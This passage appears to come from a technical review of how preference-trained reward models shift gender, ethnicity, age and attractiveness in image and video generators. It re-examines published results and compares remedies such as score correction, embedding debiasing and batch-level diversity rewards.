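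The published video generator InstructVideo, a version of ModelScope trained with HPSv2.0, produced 76% men, against 74% for ModelScope, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). T2V-Turbo, a published version of VideoCrafter-2 trained with HPSv2.1 and two video models, produced 92% men, against 88% for VideoCrafter-2 (p = 0.009). But in Cai and colleagues' own experiment, HPSv2.1 greatly reduced the share of men in the same family of generators.

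The two video models may have offset the effect of HPSv2.1, or HPSv2.1 may have had a smaller weight. Distillation may also explain part of the increase, since the distilled generator in the table produced 90% men without any reward training. The choice of reward model is therefore not enough to predict which way a generator's gender balance will move.

### Recomputing the share of White people

For ethnicity, Cai and colleagues used prompts that mentioned only "a person". They report how far each group's share is from an equal share, which they define as one-seventh (14.3%) because they used seven groups. A group that never appears would therefore have a deviation of −0.143, the lowest possible value. Yet the table gives −0.238 for Black people in the original generator's videos, which would mean a share of −9.5%.

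The deviations make sense if the equal share is one divided by the number of groups that appear. Four groups appear in the original generator's videos, with deviations of 0.6405 for White, −0.2381 for Black, −0.2333 for East Asian and −0.1690 for Middle Eastern people. These add up to zero apart from rounding, as deviations from an equal share must. Adding the equal share of 0.25 to each gives shares of 89.0%, 1.2%, 1.7% and 8.1%.

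| Reward model used in training | Groups that appear | Equal share | Published White deviation | Recomputed White share | White people in 420 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 25% | +0.641 | 89.0% | 374 |
| HPSv2.0 | 2 | 50% | +0.367 | 86.7% | 364 |
| HPSv2.1 | 2 | 50% | +0.429 | 92.9% | 390 |
| PickScore | 5 | 20% | +0.683 | 88.3% | 371 |

The last column provides a further check on the correction. There are 420 videos, ten for each of 42 prompts, and every recomputed share corresponds to a whole number of videos. This would be unlikely if the correction were wrong.

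Two of Cai and colleagues' conclusions about ethnicity conflict with the changes in White people's share. After training with HPSv2.1, that share rose by almost four points, but the paper reports an improved balance because the published deviation fell by 0.21. The deviation fell only because two groups had disappeared from the videos, which raised the equal share it is measured against from 25% to 50%. With HPSv2.0, White people's share fell by about two points, although the paper's summary describes HPSv2.0 as reinforcing the preference for them.

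The significance tests in the appendix have the same problem. They show a highly significant drop in the White deviation after training with HPSv2.0, from 0.688 to 0.367, but these values correspond to White shares of about 89% and 87%. The text also wrongly reports a large fall in Latino representation for HPSv2.1. The figure it gives, −0.4352, is the change in the gender score for videos of Latino people. With the neutral prompts, the main table shows no Latino people before or after this training.

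None of the three reward models clearly changed the share of White people. The rise with HPSv2.1 is just under two standard errors if the 420 videos are independent, but videos made from the same prompt probably aren't. The automatic ethnicity labels also matched the majority of three human annotators in only 83% of the videos checked, compared with 99% for gender. In the two published pairs, the recomputed White share rose from 97% to 98% in one and stayed at 89% in the other.

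The loss of variety is more noticeable. Black and East Asian people appeared in 12 of the original generator's 420 videos and in none after training with HPSv2.0 or HPSv2.1. A reward can hardly bring back a group that the generator never draws, because the exponential formula multiplies the original probability, so a probability of zero stays zero. In Cai and colleagues' test, HPSv2.1 gave its highest scores to pictures of Latino people, but the generator drew none, so training had no existing share to increase.

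These results appear to conflict with the steering experiment, in which HPS turned almost nine in ten non-White people White. The video generator already drew White people 89% of the time, which left little room for an increase. But if HPSv2.0 had changed the remaining people at the same rate, the White share would have risen to about 99% instead of falling slightly. The two teams' tests of the reward models disagreed in the same way, with HPS ranking White people first in one set of pictures and last in the other.

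### Stability across frames

A person's perceived gender or ethnicity can also change between frames of a generated video. Cai and colleagues labelled 16 frames of each video and counted the videos in which all 16 labels agreed.

| Reward model used in training | Same gender in every frame | Same ethnicity in every frame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 56.7% |
| HPSv2.0 | 98.3% | 70.5% |
| HPSv2.1 | 94.4% | 83.3% |
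| PickScore | 94.1% | 75.6% |

Training made people's appearance steadier in every case. The researchers consider this a danger because a stereotyped video without flicker looks more natural, so viewers may be less likely to notice that anything is wrong. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure viewers' reactions.

Steadier labels don't by themselves show bias. Labels also became steadier with HPSv2.1 and PickScore, which brought the generator closer to an even gender split. Sharper faces would make the labels steadier even if the person hadn't changed. A face that drifts between two ethnic groups is a fault in the video, so removing the drift doesn't reduce diversity in any useful sense.

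### Younger and more attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues tested both steering and training on pictures of faces. For steering, they used ReNO with HPSv2.1 on 5,000 pictures from each of three generators, with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", and used a separate model to estimate attractiveness from 0 to 1. After 20 steps, the average had risen from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. The HPSv2.1 scores also rose, even though the pictures no longer matched the prompt. A user who wants an ordinary or unattractive face may therefore be unable to get one.

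In a smaller test with 300 pictures from PixArt-α, the researchers compared prompts for an unattractive face, an attractive face and "a face". Attractiveness rose with all three prompts. Most faces kept the same perceived gender, but 61 changed from male to female and only three from female to male. When perceived age changed, the face nearly always looked younger, most often 16 to 24. The classifier labelled every face White before and after, so this test can't show whether steering affects race.

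Abdel Magid and colleagues found the opposite shift when they steered pictures of people at work. Steering with ImageReward turned many women into men. The reward models differed, but so did the prompts, and a reward model can score feminine features higher in plain portraits while scoring men higher in many occupations.

Training had similar effects to steering. Mannering and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1, and a generator of celebrity portraits with PickScore, using the score's gradient to update the generator's weights. Average attractiveness rose in both over three rounds of training. They then had the portrait generator draw 1,000 faces from the same starting noise before and after training. The faces became younger and more feminine, and non-White faces often became White.

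The portrait generator gives the clearest evidence here that training with PickScore can change perceived race, because each new face can be compared with the old one made from the same noise. But the generator can draw only celebrity-style portraits, and there was no comparison with training on a neutral score.

As with the edited portraits, attractiveness is hard to separate from youth and femininity. The attractiveness model was trained mainly on ratings of celebrity photographs and matches those ratings 81% of the time. If the ratings favoured young women, the rise in attractiveness and the shift towards younger, more feminine faces may be the same change measured twice.

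### Loss of variety

Strong training can also make the people in a generator's pictures look more alike. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with FLUX and HPSv2.1 in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They prompted for a wide range of people and measured how similar the resulting faces were, with higher scores meaning less variety. The original generator scored 0.280. It scored 0.348 after training with DanceGRPO and 0.391 after training with Flow-GRPO, both reinforcement learning methods. After training, some prompts for different people produced nearly identical faces.

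The generator's HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.31 to about 0.36 with both methods, while its score on a test of following instructions about objects fell from 0.66 to 0.52. This matches the exponential formula, which predicts that a large β makes the generator concentrate on a narrow range of pictures that the reward model rates highly and do worse on other things users want.

Adding CLIP's score to the reward prevented the loss of facial variety with these two methods, lowering the figures to 0.252 and 0.276. But with a third method, SRPO, faces were slightly more varied than the original generator's after training with HPSv2.1 alone (0.259) and less varied when CLIP was included (0.306). The effect depends on the training method as well as the reward model. The figures measure only how alike the faces are, not which gender or race they converge on.

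### Direct preference optimisation and current generators

Developers can also train a generator on preference labels without a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this by using the exponential formula in reverse. It treats the logarithm of how much more likely training has made a picture as that picture's reward, and raises this reward for the chosen picture relative to the rejected one. In the ideal case, DPO enlarges a preference in the labels as much as training on a reward model does.

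DPO uses no reward model that could pass on CLIP's associations. Training the same generator on the same labels, once with DPO and once with a reward model, would help show how much of the final bias comes from the reward model's pretraining.

In *DETONATE*, Prasad, Borah and colleagues (2025) tested a variant of DPO on Stable Diffusion XL using hateful prompts about race, disability and gender. They report that the variant produced more respectful pictures than a reinforcement learning method. This comparison does not measure who appears when a prompt is neutral.

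Preference training is now common. In August 2026, Mannering and colleagues checked the documentation of 18 generators with downloadable weights on a popular public leaderboard. Ten had some form of preference training, three had none, and the documentation for the other five was unclear. Comparing the ten with the three wouldn't isolate the effect of preference training, because the generators also differ in their pretraining data and design. Outsiders can usually test only the finished version of a commercial generator, so they can measure its bias but can't tell which stage of training caused it.

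Even with both versions available, the comparison depends on settings such as the guidance scale, which controls how strongly a picture follows the prompt. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that the mix of people can change with this setting, and that a correction that works at one value may fail at another. If a developer changes the default scale when releasing a newly trained version, a shift in who appears could come from the setting instead of the training. Auditors would have to test both versions at several values to separate the two effects.

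## Ways to reduce bias from preference training

Developers can reduce bias when they collect preference labels, when they turn the labels into a score, or when they train a generator on that score. Researchers have tested remedies at the last two stages much more than at the first, although only better labels would keep annotators' own preferences out of the data.

### Collecting different labels

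The easiest change is to reword the instructions. Participants in the ranking experiment still favoured attractive faces when the instructions asked about fidelity, so wording can at best weaken this preference. Mannering and colleagues nonetheless expect rewording to be a more durable remedy than correcting scores afterwards. They also point to ImageRewardDB, whose workers write descriptions and give numerical quality ratings before they rank anything, which may make them look longer and think more about quality. ImageReward was the least affected of the five preference models, though not necessarily for this reason. To test this fairly, researchers could have people judge the same pictures under both procedures and train a reward model on each set of answers. Asking only about fidelity also discards information about taste that many developers want.

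Separate ratings for fidelity, beauty and fit to the prompt would let developers decide which qualities to reward. They may not be enough to prevent bias, because people tend to credit attractive people with other good qualities, and raters could give pictures of them higher fidelity ratings too. MPS was designed to learn preferences on several dimensions, but it still favoured attractive faces.

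More varied annotators change the average preference, but a reward model still learns only one average. If developers also record who made each choice, they can compare groups or train separate scores for them. Taylor and colleagues call for this kind of pluralism instead of a single measure of beauty. This approach requires personal data and many more labels. Detecting a 55% preference takes roughly 400 comparisons, so checking each of the 30 groups in *Whose View of Safety?* would take about 12,000.

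Developers can also choose pairs in which picture quality doesn't depend on who is shown. Cai and colleagues used matched pairs to create a preference in their reversed-label experiment, but labelling the same pairs as ties could weaken one. Suppose 1,000 ordinary comparisons show a 55% preference for men, and the developer adds 9,000 ties. The average preference falls to 50.5%, and the Bradley-Terry gap falls from 0.20 to 0.02. This method is untested, and it works only if the tied pictures are equally good.

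### Correcting the score

Mannering and colleagues left the reward models unchanged and adjusted their scores. If S is the original score and A is the attractiveness that a classifier predicts from the picture, then

adjusted score = S + β₀ × A + β₁

When a model favours attractive faces, β₀ is negative, so the formula subtracts more from their scores. The researchers choose β₀ and β₁ to minimise

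squared change in the score + λ × mutual information between A and the adjusted score

Mutual information measures how much A reveals about the adjusted score, and is zero if the two are independent. The first term keeps the adjusted score close to the original, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The correction was fitted on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested on another 9,000 from each. When HPSv3 scored images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correction reduced the correlation between score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all 20 combinations of generator and reward model, the highest correlation after correction was 0.11.

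The adjustment is small. If the relationship is linear, reducing the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09 means subtracting about a quarter of a standard deviation from the score for each standard deviation of attractiveness. The adjusted scores would still correlate at 0.97 with the originals.

The correction's weak point is its attractiveness classifier, which was trained on particular people's ratings of photographs. If the classifier underrates one group's faces by half a standard deviation, the correction raises that group's scores by about 0.12 standard deviations, whether or not the reward model had penalized that group. The test used attractiveness values from the same classifier, so it couldn't reveal such an error.

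The correction also can't remove a bias that is unrelated to predicted attractiveness, A. Two pictures with the same A keep the same gap between their scores, so if a reward model scores a male pilot above an equally attractive female pilot, it still does so afterwards. Developers could add terms for gender, age and race, but each would need its own classifier. They would also have to turn off the attractiveness correction when a user asks for an attractive face. Mannering and colleagues tested the adjusted scores on finished pictures and didn't train a generator on them. A generator trained on these scores might learn to produce faces that the classifier misjudges.

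Chen and colleagues, who found that FLUX drew more similar faces after training with HPSv2.1, developed a correction that needs no classifier. They noticed that HPSv2.1 overrates glossy pictures and that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowers those scores. Instead of choosing such words by hand, they learned a vector that shifts the prompt's embedding inside the reward model, then trained the generator on the shifted score. Facial similarity ended at 0.251, slightly below its level before training, whereas uncorrected training with Flow-GRPO had raised it sharply. The HPSv2.1 score rose only to 0.343, compared with 0.367 without the correction. Because the vector doesn't target a named attribute, it could reduce biases that nobody has listed, but it is hard to tell which ones.

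### Removing a gender direction

PickScore and HPSv2 compare an embedding of the prompt with one of the picture, so developers could apply the word embedding correction described earlier to the prompt's embedding. If t is the prompt's embedding, and m and w are the embeddings of matched pictures of a man and a woman, all scaled to length 1, the gap between the two cosine similarities is the dot product of t with m − w. Removing the part of t that lies along m − w makes the gap zero. But another pair of pictures will differ in a slightly different direction, perhaps because hair or clothing also changes, and some of its gap will remain.

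Gonen and Goldberg described a related weakness in word embeddings in 2019. Removing the gender direction still left words with similar stereotypes close together, and much of the bias could still be recovered from the vectors. The limits of Ethayarajh and colleagues' proof, described earlier, may explain why. Developers can remove more directions until a simple classifier can no longer detect gender, but a more flexible one may still detect it. Each removal also risks deleting information needed for prompts such as "a pregnant woman".

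How much the remaining information matters depends on how the embedding is used. A reward model that only takes a dot product can't use everything that a flexible classifier could recover. A generator passes the prompt's embedding through many more layers, so it may be able to use more of it. Correcting bias can also have side effects. Al Sahili and colleagues' correction of CLIP reduced gender skew but increased racial skew.

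### Penalties, neutral rewards and opposed rewards

A stronger penalty for moving away from the original generator limits how much training can enlarge a small gap in scores, but it also limits how much quality improves. Developers have to find the right strength by trial and error.

*DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual penalty is also too weak early in generation. A generator removes noise in steps, and the first third of the steps accounts for about 66% of the change in how varied the pictures are. The penalty is weakest in those steps because its formula divides by the variance of the noise, which is largest at the start. *DiverseGRPO* replaced it with a penalty concentrated on the early steps and added a bonus for variety. Together, these changes increased visual diversity by 13–18% at the same quality, though this measure doesn't show whether the mix of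 people changed.

Even a perfect penalty would only preserve the original generator's mix, including any skew. A neutral reward doesn't correct the skew either. For training without a penalty, Liu and colleagues describe how the share w of one kind of picture changes:

rate of change of w = w × (average reward of that kind − average reward of all pictures)

If pictures of men and women score equally well, the difference in brackets is zero, so a generator that starts with 90% men stays at 90%. Contrary to what Cai and colleagues expected, the imbalance persists but doesn't grow.

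A reward designed to oppose the existing bias does shift the gender mix, as the reversed-label experiment showed, but nothing stops the shift at an even split. Under the exponential formula, a bonus that raises women's share from 10% to 50% multiplies their odds by nine. The same bonus would raise women's share to 90% for an activity that already had 50% women. Cai and colleagues suggest adjusting the proportions of man-preferred and woman-preferred pairs until the overall bias is smallest. Unless the proportions also vary by activity, some activities would probably still overshoot while others fell short.

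### Rewarding variety across a batch

A reward that depends on several pictures at once can avoid overshooting. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, MultiMaxPO. It scores each of k pictures for showing each group, takes the highest score for each group, and adds up these scores, so a second picture of a group that already has a clear example adds little to the reward.

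If every picture clearly shows one group, and a group appears with probability q, its expected contribution is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

which is the chance that at least one of the k pictures shows it. With two groups and k = 2, a generator with a 90/10 split gets 0.99 + 0.19, or 1.18. One with a 50/50 split gets 0.75 + 0.75, or 1.50, the highest possible total. With k = 1 every split gets a total of 1, so there is no incentive to change.

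The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium this way, using CLIP to estimate five categories of perceived race. They then tested it by generating 16 pictures for each of 200 occupations. The table uses labels from FairFace, a classifier that was not used in training. The table's second column converts their fairness score into the percentage of pictures that would have to show a different group for all groups to appear equally often.

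| Method | Pictures that would have to change | PickScore | CLIP match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 40% | 0.784 | 0.222 |
| FairImagen (edits prompt embeddings) | 39% | 0.731 | 0.152 |
| Weak Guidance (changes the guidance, not the weights) | 21% | 0.733 | 0.156 |
| Reward for each picture separately (k = 1) | 38% | 0.769 | 0.218 |
| Reward based on counts of each group | 35% | 0.784 | 0.222 |
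| MultiMaxPO | 18% | 0.793 | 0.225 |

MultiMaxPO came closest to equal shares without lowering either quality measure. FairImagen barely made the shares more equal here, and it made the pictures match their prompts much less well.

The table combines all occupations, so it doesn't show how much skew remains within each one. All five groups appeared in only 19% of the 16-picture batches, up from 9% before training. If the generator drew each group equally often, all five would appear in 86% of batches. Part of the overall balance may therefore come from occupations that skew towards different groups and offset each other.

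The gains were also smaller on FLUX.1-dev, where the share of pictures that would have to change fell from 49% to 34%. Training FLUX on neutral prompts about people didn't improve the gender balance for occupations, because the two kinds of prompt were skewed towards opposite genders. Like any reward, this one can't add a group that the generator never draws. Onoda and colleagues used only automatic labels and left human evaluation to future work.

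The count-based reward in the table follows Fair-GRPO, a method developed in *HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). If a batch of 16 pictures shows 12 men and 4 women, each picture of a man gets a reward of log(4/12), or −1.10, and each picture of a woman gets +1.10. With eight of each, both rewards are zero. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the method raised a combined diversity score for gender, age and race from 0.52 to 0.68, with little change in quality. The score includes prompts such as "an aggressive person" and "a professional person", which had produced much less variety than neutral prompts.

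*HoloFair* presents the fact that the reward and the diversity score rose together as evidence that the generator didn't merely exploit flaws in the reward. But the same classifiers produced both numbers, so a classifier error could raise both. Onoda and colleagues got a weaker result for count-based rewards, using their own implementation and different classifiers. They point out that count-based rewards give no credit for a group missing from a batch, whereas their own method still rewards the image that comes closest to showing that group.

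Other variety rewards don't need demographic labels. *DiverseGRPO* groups similar pictures into clusters and gives a larger bonus to pictures in small clusters. DisCo, from *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), penalises similar faces within a picture of several people. Neither method requires a list of races, but a batch of 16 White men who look very different from one another could still score well.

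### Disagreement over the target

Any method that changes who appears needs a target, and many targets are mathematically possible. In Onoda and colleagues' objective with two groups and k = 2, the optimal odds of one group appearing rather than the other equal the ratio of their weights. To make 87% of nurses women, as in the US workforce, a developer would give women 6.7 times the weight of men. Fair-GRPO can also use unequal targets, but both teams aimed for equal shares.

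Onoda and colleagues consider equal shares suitable for prompts that leave appearance open, such as those naming an occupation, but not for prompts whose context implies a particular group. Cai and colleagues use equal shares only to detect skew, and say that they are neither a fact about the world nor a universal goal. The size of each equal share also depends on which categories are used. Onoda and colleagues count Indian people separately from East and Southeast Asian people, so the two Asian categories make up 40% of all pictures in their target. Adding a Middle Eastern category would reduce that to 33%.

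Real-world shares avoid this arbitrariness only where good statistics exist. *HoloFair*'s prompts include descriptions such as "trustworthy", which labour surveys don't measure. Matching the workforce also reproduces past exclusion. Nizam and Davis propose letting users declare a target, which suits different purposes, such as illustrating a history book or advertising a job. But many users won't declare one, so the developer still has to choose a default. Cai and colleagues want developers to consult the affected communities before making such choices. Taylor and colleagues warn that including more people in training data could worsen the harms of these systems.

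A developer who wants to undo only what preference training added would instead aim for the mix of people the generator produced before that training. For Cai and colleagues' video generator, that would mean restoring a 90% share of men.
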